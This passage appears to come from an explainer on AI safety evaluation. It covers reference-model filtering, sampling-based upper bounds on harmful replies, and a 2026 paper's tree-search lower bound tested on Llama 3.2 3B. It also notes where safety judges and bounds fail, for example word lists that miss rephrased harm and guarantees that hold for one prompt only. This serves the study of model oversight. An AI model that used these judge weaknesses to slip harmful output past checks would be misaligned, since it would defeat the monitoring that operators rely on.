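Like the unlearning described in the last section, filtering may leave a model with ordinary facts from which someone can work out a dangerous answer. And if a user pastes in a dangerous document, or a search tool finds one, the reference can repeat it. Emde and colleagues prevent this by hiding the prompt from the reference, but that makes the reference worse at assessing ordinary replies.

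A low limit would also block legitimate knowledge. If the developers removed most documents about viruses, the reference could give a correct answer to a nurse's question about a vaccine as low a probability as a dangerous answer. Raising k to allow the nurse's answer would also weaken the bound on the dangerous one.

### Estimating the probability of harm

Someone also has to check that the reference rarely gives harmful replies, for example by sampling its replies and counting the harmful ones. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) studies how to bound the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. The paper assumes a "safety oracle", such as a word list, another AI or a person, that labels any text as harmful or harmless.

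The standard method draws n replies at random. If the judge finds no harmful ones, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

With 12 replies, this is about 26%. To lower it to one in a million, the operator would need about 3.7 million replies, all harmless.

Nazeri and colleagues' main contribution is a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful reply. A model's possible replies form a tree that branches at every token, and multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that text. Their program searches for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities. Even if the search is incomplete, the total can't exceed the true probability of harm. To find harmful branches faster, the program compares the model's internal activity with its activity on known harmful replies. If this comparison guides the search poorly, the bound is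 less informative but still valid.

In one test with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, the search proved that the probability of a flagged reply was at least 0.00006%. Random sampling with the same amount of computation found no flagged replies and gave an upper bound of 4.9%. A claim that a model is safe needs an upper bound, because a lower bound can only prove that the model is capable of harm.

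Both bounds depend on the judge. In that test, the judge flagged any reply that contained one of three phrases, including the name of the acid in vinegar. It flagged one reply that would be of little use because it listed a substance as an ingredient of itself. A word list would also miss a harmful reply that used other words.

The search assumes that once a text is harmful, nothing added later can make it harmless. That is reasonable for a leaked password but not for every text. For example, "Take ten of these tablets" is dangerous advice, but adding "and you will need an ambulance" turns it into a warning.

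An operator could bound the main model's risk by sampling replies from a safe reference model. If a judge finds nothing harmful in 3.7 million of the reference's replies to a prompt, and the main model stays within 10 bits of the reference, the main model's chance of a harmful reply to that prompt is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The judge can work slowly, because no users are waiting for these replies. But if it overlooks half of all harmful replies, the true limit is about twice as high, and if it fails to recognise some type of harm, the estimate doesn't cover that type. The result also applies to only one prompt, and users can write as many as they like.
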